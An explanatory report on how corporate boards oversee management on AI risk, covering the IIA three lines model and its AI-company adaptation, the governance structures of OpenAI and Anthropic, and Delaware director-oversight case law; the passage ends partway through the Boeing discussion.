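# How boards of directors oversee management on AI risk and answer to stakeholders

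## The board's place in the three lines model

A board of directors is a company's highest governing body. It appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. It sets the company's direction and decides how much risk the company may take in pursuing it. It leaves the running of the company to management, meaning the chief executive and everyone who reports up to them. Some directors may also be executives, and in some countries the chief executive may chair the board. The other directors, called non-executive directors, work for the company part-time and learn about it mostly from the executives.

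The people with a stake in a company can seldom run it themselves, so they delegate the task to a board of directors, who delegate most of it to managers. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the professional association for staff who check an organisation's controls from within, set out the consequences in an explainer of December 2020. *The Three Lines Model* describes "two degrees of separation between the owners and what's actually going on". This distance matters, according to the explainer, because human beings can be "untrustworthy, biased, and egocentric". A board that only asks managers how things stand therefore cannot vouch for the answer.

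This can go wrong even when managers are honest. An executive who releases a product early may earn a bonus and a lead over competitors. If the product then causes harm, the executive stands to lose a job and some shares, while customers and people with no connection to the company bear the remaining losses.

A hypothetical company worth $2 billion plans a release that will earn it $100 million but has a 1% chance of causing an accident that does $50 billion of damage. The company cannot pay out more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is $20 million, and the release leaves it $80 million better off on average. The expected loss across society is $500 million, so the release costs $400 million more than it brings in. An executive who considers only the company's money will go ahead. Shareholders who consider only that money will agree, and a board that looks after shareholders alone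 has no reason to object.

### Actors and arrows

The three lines model divides the work of managing risk among the people in an organisation. The IIA's 2020 position paper describes four actors. The governing body is at the top, with management and internal audit below it. The IIA preferred "governing body" to "board" so that public bodies could use the model too. The fourth actor, external assurance providers, such as outside auditors, is outside the organisation. "Assurance" here means a statement, based on a check against set criteria, that gives people more confidence that controls work. All four actors serve the stakeholders, meaning the people and bodies with a direct or indirect interest in what the organisation does. The IIA's list of stakeholders includes shareholders, employees, customers, regulators and the public, and its explainer adds future generations.

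The "lines" are kinds of work. People in the first line make and deliver products and manage the risks that come with them. In the second line, specialists in compliance, security or risk management lend the first line their expertise, monitor what it does and challenge it. Both lines belong to management, and one team or even one person may do both kinds of work. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether governance and risk management are adequate and effective. It has to stay out of management's decisions. If the head of internal audit takes over part of the compliance work, for instance, the IIA wants a qualified third party to check that part.

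In the IIA's diagram, the arrow from the board down to management stands for delegation. The board typically sets the organisation's mission, values and risk appetite, which is the amount and kind of risk it allows management to take. It then gives management the responsibility and resources to reach the organisation's objectives. The board keeps the duty to oversee how managers use that authority.

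Management must report to the board on what it planned, what happened and what it expects to happen, as well as on risk and how it manages risk. The chief executive is usually the main channel for these reports, but the IIA allows an organisation as many others as it wants. A chief risk officer may report directly to the board, and at some regulated financial institutions the law requires this. Direct reporting gives risk specialists some independence, but the IIA still counts those who set limits and write policy as part of management, whoever receives their reports.

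In the three lines model, the board hires and dismisses the head of internal audit and approves the audit plan. Internal audit answers to the board, so directors have a source of information that management does not control.

The horizontal arrow between management and internal audit stands for coordination. The IIA writes that "independence does not imply isolation". Auditors need to talk to managers to learn which parts of the business matter most. The two also need to tell each other what they are working on, or they may duplicate work and leave some other risk uncovered.

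The board is itself accountable to the stakeholders. The IIA says much less about this relationship and focuses mainly on the inside of the organisation. Its position paper lets the board hire and fire the head of audit but doesn't name anyone who can dismiss the board.

### The board's own tasks

The IIA gives the governing body eight tasks:

- accept accountability to stakeholders for overseeing the organisation;
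- engage with stakeholders, follow their interests and communicate openly with them about whether the organisation is meeting its objectives;
- nurture a culture of ethical behaviour and accountability;
- establish structures and processes for governance, with committees where it needs them;
- delegate responsibility to management and provide the resources;
- determine the organisation's risk appetite and oversee risk management;
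- oversee compliance with legal, regulatory and ethical expectations;
- establish and oversee an independent, objective and competent internal audit function.

The IIA expects a board to answer for all this "through integrity, leadership, and transparency". It does not define the three words individually, so their meaning has to come from the board's tasks. Leadership means setting direction by choosing the mission and the risk appetite, and equipping management to work within them. Integrity covers the ethical culture and respect for law that the board must secure in the organisation. It also covers the directors' own honesty, since the explainer asks how a board can "honestly declare to the stakeholders what is going on". Transparency is mainly the open communication with stakeholders in the second task, but the IIA also uses the word for information inside the organisation, which has to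 be reliable and coherent enough to support decisions about risk. A board can have one of these qualities without the others; for example, directors might set and enforce a strict limit on risk without telling anyone outside the organisation what it is.

Under the position paper, the board must align the organisation's activities with the "prioritized interests of stakeholders", but the IIA does not settle who ranks those interests. In the invented case above, investors gain from the release and strangers lose by it, so whoever does the ranking largely decides whether the release goes ahead.

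The board has no number in the three lines model. In a footnote, the IIA grants that governing body roles "also constitute a 'line'" and explains that it left them unnumbered to avoid confusion. The Conference Board, a business research group, had complained in *Rethinking the Traditional “Three Lines of Defense” Risk Management Model*, its comment on the IIA's 2019 draft, that the draft was about three lines yet introduced the governing body as a fourth. Still, a director who takes the numbering literally may think the board only receives other people's work on risk, when the IIA has given it eight jobs.

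### From 2003 to the statement of 2026

The origin of the three lines model is uncertain. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, mentions theories that it came from the military, sport or quality control, and thinks the first explicit mention was probably in a 2003 report by the Financial Services Authority, then the United Kingdom's financial regulator. According to *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), a commentary by the risk-software company Protecht, the regulator noted that many firms already worked with "three lines of defence". The model became much more popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, which had exposed widespread failures of risk management, and banking supervisors began to recommend it.

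The IIA published its own version, *The Three Lines of Defense in Effective Risk Management and Control*, in 2013, adapting a diagram that European associations of risk managers and auditors had drawn up three years earlier. The IIA's diagram puts the board at the top, with senior management and the three lines beneath it. Critics later objected that this made the board look remote. Norman Marks, a writer on risk and governance, recalls in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines* that he asked IIA leaders at the time what the model was for. They told him that they wanted to explain internal audit and its relations with everyone else, and did not intend it as a governance framework for organisations to adopt. Organisations adopted it anyway, and in a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, which Schuett cites, 75% said that their organisation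 followed the model.

The IIA (2020) rewrote the model in July 2020 and dropped "defense" from the name because, it said, decisions about risk are as much about seizing opportunities as about defensive moves. The new paper also started from governance, whereas the old one had started from risk and control. The first two lines became parts of management, and the arrows between the board and the other actors now pointed both ways.

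On 8 July 2026 the IIA replaced that paper with a Statement of Position, an official pronouncement of its global board. Its full title is *Assurance and Advice in Support of Effective Governance: Three Lines Model* (Mims, *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, 2026). The three lines are unchanged, and the IIA still insists that internal audit be independent of management. New diagrams replace the old one (IIA Nederland, *The IIA publishes updated Statements of Position*, 2026).

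The clearest change for boards is that the IIA now calls them the model's "primary audience". It also puts more weight on accountability and on what each role contributes to oversight, and gives more advice on coordination. Under "integrated assurance", the risk, compliance and audit functions combine their findings so that directors get one picture of where checks exist and where they are missing. The IIA's newsletter for directors, *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026), quotes the statement's description of integrated assurance as "not a structural requirement" but "a more mature form of coordination". It also cites a survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals in which only 9% reported a mature effort.

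The Society for Corporate Governance (2026), an association of corporate secretaries and company lawyers, objected to a draft of the statement in March. Under the draft, boards would determine "what level and combination of assurance and advice is needed" and oversee decisions by one function to rely on another's checks. The draft also listed what makes assurance independent, including unrestricted access to information and protection from retaliation. The final wording may differ. The Society asked the IIA to make clear that the model neither creates nor expands any board obligations, and warned that others sometimes use conceptual guidance as a benchmark for judging boards. Its members advise boards, so one would expect them to resist new duties, but the objection still suggests that they think the statement could affect how boards are judged.

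Marks doubts that the final version matters much, asking, "What board or senior management action or decision does it change?" Protecht's reviewer also finds it not materially different from the 2020 text. They have a point, because the statement binds nobody and the IIA itself acknowledges that internal audit is not compulsory for every organisation. Cohn (2026) reports in *IIA urges SEC to reject NYSE audit proposal* that the New York Stock Exchange has proposed giving newly listed companies up to five years to set up an internal audit function, and that the IIA has urged the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, to reject the idea. If the proposal passed, a company could sell shares to the public for years while its board had no third line.

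### The lines in an AI company

Jonas Schuett wrote his paper as a research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. It is the most detailed attempt among these works to apply the three lines model to companies that build AI. He focuses on harm to individuals, groups and society, and mentions risks to the companies themselves only in passing. The table gives one senior role for each line in his scheme.

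| Part of the model | Senior role | Work at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Directors, with a risk committee and an audit committee | Oversees management and can replace the chief executive |
| First line | Chief technology officer | Develops AI systems and manages the risks they create |
| Second line | Chief risk officer | Advises the first line, monitors it and challenges it |
| Third line | Chief audit executive | Checks the other two lines and reports to the board |

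Responsibility in the first line starts with the lead researcher on a project at a research lab, or with the manager of a product at a large technology company, and rises to the executive in charge of research or product development. Schuett advises against splitting the executive's responsibility between several people, because that dilutes it. People in the first line look for ways a model might do harm, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and reduce it, for example by further training on selected data or by giving outsiders only restricted access. They must also keep the board informed through risk registers and documents that describe particular models and their limits.

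The chief risk officer's staff provide expertise the developers lack, such as legal knowledge or experience in testing safety filters. They draft policies, train people, and measure whether risk management works, using figures such as the number of incidents. The chief risk officer reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. Internal audit examines both the developers and the risk staff. It might hire outside experts to attack a model to find risks the developers missed, or it might check a policy on dangerous research for loopholes.

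A company's safety researchers are harder to place. They look like a second line, but Schuett found that technical safety, ethics and policy teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management, and he would rather not give them that job. He places company lawyers in the first line if they are responsible for legal compliance, and in the second if they only advise. This suggests that safety researchers who decide whether a model is fit for release are doing first-line work, and that the company needs someone else to challenge their decision.

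In 2022, Schuett wrote that neither the large technology companies nor the smaller labs appeared to have adopted the model. The large companies had internal auditors and risk managers, but they worked mostly on business risks such as lawsuits and damage to reputation. The labs usually had neither. He advised the large companies to "bring AI to internal audit" and the labs to "bring internal audit to AI". His observations are four years old and should not be taken to describe any company today, but his distinction between risks to the business and wider risks is still useful. In the invented case, a risk department that considers only risks to the business will record a possible loss of $2 billion and overlook the other $48 billion.

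### Four conditions for holding management to account

A company could fill every role in the IIA's model and still have a board that cannot restrain its executives. This report therefore uses a further test to judge whether a board can restrain them on behalf of other people. The test has four conditions, and a board must meet all of them. The conditions are not the IIA's, though two draw on its work.

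Directors must learn of a serious risk while there is still time to act, and from someone other than the managers whose conduct they are judging, because even an honest chief executive chooses what to tell the board.

*The board has the authority.* Schuett's examples of its powers are replacing the chief executive, blocking a partnership with the military and changing how the company governs risk. The board must be able to use such powers in practice. If the directors expect that dismissing the chief executive would wreck the company, they will hesitate to do it, and the chief executive will know that.

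Good oversight also depends on directors' motives. Even well-informed directors with all the power they could want would approve the $100 million release if they counted only the company's gains and losses. Whose gains and losses they count depends on their legal duties, their pay and shareholdings, and whom they feel they owe their seats to. The three lines model helps little here because better reports do not change what a director wants.

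*Someone can correct the board if it fails.* Boards can be lazy, captured or wrong, so someone outside the board must be able to find out and replace the directors, sue them or impose a penalty. At most companies, shareholders elect the directors and can vote them out. In the invented case, the shareholders are content, and the people who would bear the $48 billion have no vote.

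## To whom the board is accountable

A board can be "accountable to stakeholders" in three senses. Directors may consider stakeholders' interests when making a decision, they may explain the decision to stakeholders afterwards, or stakeholders may be able to remove or sue the directors. In the invented case of the $2 billion company, the directors could carefully consider the $48 billion that other people stand to lose, publish their reasons and approve the release anyway. They would be accountable in the first two senses, but the people at risk could not have stopped or replaced them.

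The IIA asks boards only to consider and to explain. Company law governs removal and lawsuits, and gives both mostly to shareholders.

### What shareholders can do

OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated in Delaware, as are most large American companies. Under Delaware law, shareholders elect the directors, and the holders of a majority of the votes can usually remove a director without giving a reason. A shareholder who thinks the directors have breached their duties can bring a derivative suit, a lawsuit on the company's behalf in which any damages go to the company. Someone injured by the company's product can sue the company, but normally can't sue the directors for running it badly.

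Directors of an ordinary corporation may look after customers, staff or the public if this plausibly helps shareholders in the long run, and courts seldom second-guess them. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), however, a Delaware court struck down a defence that the two controlling shareholders of Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, had set up against eBay, a minority shareholder. The two said they wanted to protect the site's culture of public service, but the court held that directors of a for-profit company may not pursue such an aim without regard to its value for shareholders.

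Shareholders' power to remove directors depends on how the company distributes votes. Many founders keep a class of shares with extra votes so that they can sell most of the company and still choose its board. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Mark Zuckerberg held about 61% of the votes at Meta in 2025, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held just over half at Alphabet, Google's parent. Other shareholders in these companies can still vote and sue, but they cannot remove a director whom the founders want to keep.

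Investors haven't obviously suffered from founder control. Ritter found that technology companies with several share classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years on the market, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. Founders of unusually promising companies may be better able to demand extra votes, so the figures don't show that founder control causes the difference. They also measure returns to investors, who can profit from a company that harms other people. A founder with a majority of the votes can overrule investors whether they want a hasty release or fear one.

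### The public benefit corporation

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people the company materially affects, and a specific public benefit set out in the company's charter, the founding document it files with the state. Delaware created the form in 2013. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public, gives the company's public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long term.

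The balancing duty mainly protects directors who want to do more than make money. The Craigslist founders would have had a much better argument if they had run a public benefit corporation. But the Delaware statute gives the other people whose interests directors must balance almost no way to enforce the duty. Directors owe no duty to anyone merely for having an interest in the public benefit. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Even then, the directors win if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and made a decision that some person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve.

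The shareholding needed to sue Anthropic's directors has fallen sharply. In May 2026 investors valued the company at $965 billion, so a 2% stake was worth about $19 billion. The threshold is now $2 million, or about 24,100 shares at the $83 price in the public offering that closed on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). A charity worried about AI safety could now buy enough shares to sue, but only as a shareholder, and it would have to overcome a standard that strongly favours the directors.

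Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) said some investors might discount Anthropic's stock because of the balancing duty. They might worry that directors will use the freedom the duty gives them. Shareholders can also end a company's status as a public benefit corporation. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began as one in Nevada in 2023 and gave up the status the next year.

Anthropic does not consider the public benefit corporation form sufficient. It writes in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the form lets directors balance public interests against profit but "does not make the directors of the corporation directly accountable to other stakeholders". Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore each added a body that can choose directors and isn't an ordinary investor.

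### A nonprofit parent at OpenAI

OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025 and kept it under a nonprofit parent, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware each obtained commitments from OpenAI before agreeing not to oppose the plan. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors. It also gives the board the power to remove them, but does not call that power sole. State AG Report, summarizing Delaware's terms, describes both powers as exclusive.

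The Foundation's power to appoint directors comes from a special class of stock, Class N, which only the Foundation's own board can decide to give up. This power does not depend on how much of the company the Foundation owns. The Foundation has a 26% stake, according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). Microsoft received 27% in the restructuring (Virginia Business, *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, 2025) but cannot appoint any directors. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or create new shares that carry votes for directors, so investors cannot outvote the Foundation by issuing themselves more stock.

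The two attorneys general also changed what the company's directors may consider. On safety and security issues, directors must consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, counts 20 concessions by OpenAI and considers this one the most important. In the invented case, a board under this rule could not consider the $100 million. But the rule applies only if someone first decides that a release raises a safety question and is not just a commercial matter, and the memorandum does not define a safety issue. A committee of the Foundation can also halt releases.

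The Foundation has no shareholders, and its directors choose their own successors. They owe duties to the mission and to the charity's "public beneficiaries", but members of the public generally cannot sue to enforce a charity's duties. The attorney general does that for them. California's attorney general has several practical powers under the memorandum:

- The Foundation must give 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission or a weakening of its right to appoint directors.
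- The attorney general may hire experts to review such a step and charge the reasonable cost to the Foundation.
- Members of a Foundation committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior people from the company every quarter.
- Disputes about the agreement go to a court in San Francisco, and neither party can end the agreement alone.

An attorney general who receives notice of a proposal cannot veto it, and has to persuade the Foundation or go to court to stop it. The public still has some indirect power over OpenAI's chief executive. Voters in California and Delaware each elect an attorney general, who can sue the Foundation. The Foundation's board can replace the company's directors, and those directors can dismiss the chief executive. Each of these people may decide not to act, and nobody outside the two states can vote for either attorney general.

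The Foundation also has a financial interest in the company it is supposed to restrain. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, put its equity at about $130 billion and said it would receive more if the company reached a valuation milestone. A decision that took a tenth off the company's value would cost the Foundation about $13 billion that it could have spent on its mission, so even sincere directors may hesitate to make one. Many of them also sit on the company's board, although the terms in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) required at least two to be off it within a year. OpenAI did not respond when the news site CalMatters asked about safeguards for the Foundation's independence, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

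Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the result "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission" but a substantial improvement on the first proposal. That seems fair. Investors cannot remove the directors, and a public official has a defined role, but it is much less certain that the Foundation would be willing to use its power against a company that makes up most of its wealth.

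### A trust and a founders' share at Anthropic

Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to choose most of the company's directors. The trust has seats for five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company. The trust's outside lawyers explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that it is a "purpose trust", which trustees manage to achieve a purpose rather than to benefit particular people. The trust holds the only Class T share, which carries no right to profits but lets the trustees elect and remove four of the company's seven directors.

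Anthropic's seven co-founders hold the only Class F share through a company they own. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Holders of the ordinary Class A shares split the remaining 49.9%, however many shares they own between them. Anthropic's Class N shares normally have no vote and belong mainly to business partners such as Amazon and Google, whereas OpenAI's Class N stock gives the Foundation control of that company.

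If every outside shareholder opposed the founders on a shareholder proposal, the founders would still win by at least 50.1% to 49.9%. Their real majority is larger because, as Lichtenberg reports, each also owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, but neither those gifts nor an issue of new stock would reduce the votes of the Class F share.

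A majority of the founders must agree on how to vote the Class F share. Otherwise, its votes follow the split among Class A shareholders. While all seven founders remain, four can therefore decide any general vote. The share disappears only once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, so if only three remained, two of them could cast 50.1% of the votes.

Each director has one vote in the boardroom, and the 50.1% does not count there. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, rightly warns against adding the trust's power and the founders' power together as if they were shares of one vote. If the trust's four directors agree, they can outvote the other three. They could dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive or hold back a model, and the founders could not respond by voting the four off the board.

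The trustees cannot give these directors orders, and under the prospectus they have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. If the four approved a release that the trustees thought reckless, the trustees could advise against it or remove the four and elect others who might vote differently. The trustees would need to know about the release in time to do either. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), the company must warn them before certain major actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model.

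Some decisions need the approval of both groups. Under Delaware law, a merger or a change to the charter normally goes first to the board and then to a shareholder vote. The trust's four directors can stop a sale of the company at the first stage, and the founders can stop it at the second.

The trust's majority is less secure than "four of seven" suggests. The prospectus refers to a majority of the "authorized" directors, which means a majority of seats, including empty ones. On 7 October 2026, before the offering, one of the trust's four seats had been vacant since May, as loops pointed out. That left three directors elected by the trust and three others: Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is the company's president, and a director elected by investors. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so he could have decided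 a 3–3 vote on whether to delay a product, even though the board was judging his plan. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the seat.

Employees may matter too. Anthropic planned to give employees other than its co-founders a special class of shares, Class E, whose votes would break ties on some corporate issues, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, a trust that turned against the chief executive would need the support of much of the staff. OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive in November 2023.

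The founders helped choose the first trustees, and trustees now elect their own successors for one-year terms. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on so few people was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". In October 2026 four of the five seats were filled: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The prospectus lists AI safety among the fields in which trustees are meant to have expertise, but none of the four became known for work in that field. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

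Outsiders cannot easily correct the trustees. Unlike a family trust, a purpose trust has no beneficiaries who can sue if the trustees neglect them, so its founding agreement or a court has to name someone to enforce it. Anthropic had not published its trust's founding agreement when loops wrote in October.

Because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from having a fully independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from October 2026. Once the founders' share is gone, according to the same report, ordinary shareholders will gain influence over the remaining seats. They will have to use it slowly, because directors will then serve three-year terms, with about a third of the board up for election each year.

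### Five companies compared

Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX are ordinary corporations controlled by their founders. Musk holds most of the votes in SpaceX, which took over xAI in 2026. The table covers the boards of the parent companies.

| Company | Who elects the directors | Who can remove them | Who can sue | The public's voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Foundation's board | The Foundation's board | Shareholders can sue the company's directors; attorneys general can sue the Foundation | Indirect, through the two attorneys general |
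| Anthropic | The trust elects four of seven; the founders' votes normally decide the other three | The trust removes its four; shareholders, led by the founders, remove the rest | Shareholders, with a $2 million minimum for suits over the balancing duty | No vote; the trustees are meant to keep the public benefit in view |
| Alphabet | Shareholders; Page and Brin have just over half of the votes | The same shareholders | Shareholders | None in the choice of directors |
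| Meta | Shareholders; Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes | The same shareholders | Shareholders | None in the choice of directors |
| SpaceX, including xAI | Shareholders; Musk has most of the votes | Shareholders, so in practice Musk | Shareholders, subject to limits in Texas law | None in the choice of directors |

SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, which since 2025 has let listed companies set a minimum shareholding of up to 3% for bringing a derivative suit. In a $1 trillion company, a 3% stake is worth $30 billion. If one person controls the votes and the company adopts such a rule, the other shareholders can do little more than sell their shares.

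### One master or several

Shareholder primacy is the view that directors should answer to shareholders alone and that contracts and legislation should protect everyone else. The economist Michael Jensen made a well-known case for it in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2001), arguing that a manager who has to maximise several things at once has no principled way to choose between them and can defend almost any decision. Investors can check a board that works for them because they can see the company's profits and daily share price. A board that works for humanity could defend releasing an AI system by pointing to the patients it would help, or delaying it by pointing to the accidents the delay would prevent, and nobody could easily prove the board wrong.

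Some evidence suggests that broad promises to stakeholders change little. In 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, published a statement in which 181 of them committed to serving all stakeholders. Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita, in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), asked the companies which person or body had approved the commitment. Of the 48 that replied, 47 said their boards had not. A chief executive who expected the statement to change how the company did business would probably have asked the board first.

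A share price reflects only the losses that reach shareholders, which weakens the argument from measurement. In the invented case, the price should rise when the board approves the release, because the company expects to gain $80 million. The people who may lose $48 billion have no contracts with the company to protect them, and a lawsuit after the accident can't recover money the company doesn't have. Legislators could fix this by requiring the company to insure against the full $50 billion in losses. A fair premium would be about $500 million, so the release would lose $400 million and a board that cared only about profit would reject it. Shareholder primacy is therefore much easier to defend where the law makes a company pay for the harm it risks.

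Many shareholders might not want the release to go ahead. Take an investor who owns 1% of every company, and suppose that the whole $48 billion of outside damage would fall on those companies. On average, the investor gains $0.8 million from the release and loses $4.8 million elsewhere. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, brought a similar claim in a Delaware court, arguing that the directors owed duties to shareholders as owners of diversified portfolios. The court dismissed the case, *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, in 2024 and held that directors serve shareholders as investors in that company. So shareholders who would prefer caution cannot sue a board for ignoring their other holdings, and at Meta they cannot outvote Zuckerberg.

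The best argument for making boards accountable to stakeholders is that investors who dislike a risk can sell their shares, while bystanders cannot escape it. Those at risk should therefore have someone who can remove the directors, rather than having to rely on directors' promises to consider them. This could be workable, since in German companies with more than 2,000 employees, the employees elect half of the supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses the executives, although the shareholders' side can choose the chair, who has the casting vote. But employees are easy to identify and can hold an election, whereas an AI accident could injure anyone. Employees may also gain from a risky release through their jobs and shares.

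Someone else then has to speak for the public, and may do it badly. Jensen's objection applies fully to a public benefit corporation without a trust or foundation, where directors weigh three interests and only shareholders can challenge the result. It has less force against OpenAI's rule that the mission comes above everything else on safety, though there is no equivalent of a daily share price for judging how well directors serve humanity. Unlike a plaintiff in court, the trust and the Foundation can replace a director whose judgement they distrust without proving a breach of duty. Shareholders have always had that power over an ordinary board, but they lose money if they choose badly, whereas Anthropic's trustees would not. The trustees also depend on one another's votes for their own seats.

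## When directors are liable for failing to oversee

Shareholders who cannot outvote a founder can still sue the directors. A claim that directors failed to supervise management usually rests on the duty of oversight, which Delaware lawyers call the Caremark duty after the case that established it. Directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings serious risks to their attention, and they must not knowingly ignore the warnings they get. A director who breaches this duty in principle personally owes the company damages, but few shareholder suits get that far.

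### A duty to be informed

Directors once had a good defence if nobody had told them about wrongdoing. In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), a manufacturer's employees had broken competition law. The Delaware Supreme Court held that directors with no cause for suspicion did not have to run "a corporate system of espionage" to catch them.

William Allen, then chief judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears company law cases without a jury, narrowed that defence in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996). Caremark was a health care company with about 7,000 employees and ninety branches. Federal law barred it from paying doctors to refer government-funded patients. It paid doctors for research and advice, and some of them also referred patients to it. Prosecutors alleged that one Minneapolis doctor had received over $1.1 million to distribute a growth hormone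 and had done almost none of the consulting in his contract. Caremark pleaded guilty to one count of mail fraud and paid about $250 million in total to public bodies and private insurers.

Shareholders sued the directors for failing to supervise the staff. The two sides agreed to settle in return for new compliance procedures, and Allen had to decide whether this was fair to the company. He approved the settlement because he thought the claims were extremely weak. Lawyers had told the board that the contracts were legal, and the company had an internal audit plan, an ethics manual and a hotline for reporting misconduct.

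But Allen also wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has an information and reporting system they consider adequate. They are liable only for a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, such as never trying to set one up. Allen admitted that this test was "quite high" and thought it was probably good for shareholders, since capable people might refuse to join boards if they could easily lose their savings over an employee's crime.

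### Two ways to breach the duty

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's test ten years later in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Holland recounts that two men had used accounts at a Tennessee branch of the bank AmSouth to run a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with later investors' money. The bank's staff failed to file the suspicious activity reports that federal law required, and AmSouth paid $50 million in fines and penalties.

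The court held that directors can breach the duty of oversight in two ways:

- They "utterly failed" to put any reporting system or controls in place.
- They had a system but "consciously failed to monitor or oversee its operations", and so kept themselves from learning about problems that needed their attention. Lawyers also use this second form for boards that ignore warnings, or "red flags".

In both cases, directors are liable only if they knew they were not doing their job. Holland therefore treated the breach as disloyalty rather than carelessness. The distinction matters because a Delaware company's charter may free its directors from paying damages for carelessness, even gross carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. If a company has such a clause, directors who supervised very badly but in good faith owe no damages.

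AmSouth's directors won. The bank had a compliance department of nineteen people, whose head briefed the board every year, and a board committee reviewed the compliance programme every quarter. A federal regulator had concluded that the programme "lacked adequate board and management oversight", but the court was deciding whether the directors had acted in bad faith, not whether the programme was good enough, and Holland warned against equating "a bad outcome with bad faith".

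### Getting past the motion to dismiss

Directors normally respond to an oversight suit by filing a motion to dismiss, a request that the judge end the case before any witnesses testify. The judge assumes that the shareholders' specific allegations are true and decides whether they would support a claim. If the judge lets the case continue, the directors often settle, so this early ruling is usually the most important one.

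Shareholders face another obstacle because the claim belongs to the company, and the board normally decides whether the company sues. They must first either ask the board to act or show that at least half of its members could not consider the request impartially, for instance because those directors would probably be liable themselves. They have to show this with detailed facts before they can demand evidence from the other side, so they mostly use minutes and other records that Delaware law lets shareholders inspect. *Delaware Court Blocks Discovery to Support Demand Futility in Boeing Suit*, published by Today's General Counsel, reports that the judge in a later suit against Boeing refused to let shareholders use documents the company had already handed over in a parallel federal case.

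The case against Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker, shows what shareholders can do with board minutes alone. Three people died in 2015 after listeria bacteria spread through the company's factories. Blue Bell recalled all its products, laid off more than a third of its staff and had to accept new investment that diluted existing shareholders. One shareholder sued, and the Court of Chancery dismissed the case because it thought his real complaint was that the company's controls had worked badly.

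The Supreme Court reversed that decision in Strine's opinion in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Managers had received five positive listeria tests in 2013 and ten in 2014, but the minutes of those years' board meetings mentioned only that an outside sanitation audit had gone well. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time for the subject and no rule about what managers had to report. Blue Bell's directors pointed out that the company had safety manuals and that government inspectors visited the factories. Strine replied that these showed only what management was doing. The board itself had to try to monitor the company's central compliance risks, and food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold little but ice cream.

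Strine's opinion required only that directors honestly try to set up a good oversight system. He cited a 2015 decision about General Motors, whose customers had died. The court ruled in favour of the directors because the carmaker had a system for reporting risk to the board and the shareholders only wanted a better one.

### Boeing, twice

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let most of a shareholder suit proceed on both forms of the duty. According to The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021), she found that the shareholders had adequately alleged that the board had no means of overseeing safety before the first crash and ignored red flags between the two. The board had to monitor safety itself, even though Boeing was a much larger and more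 varied company than Blue Bell and a federal regulator had to approve its aircraft.

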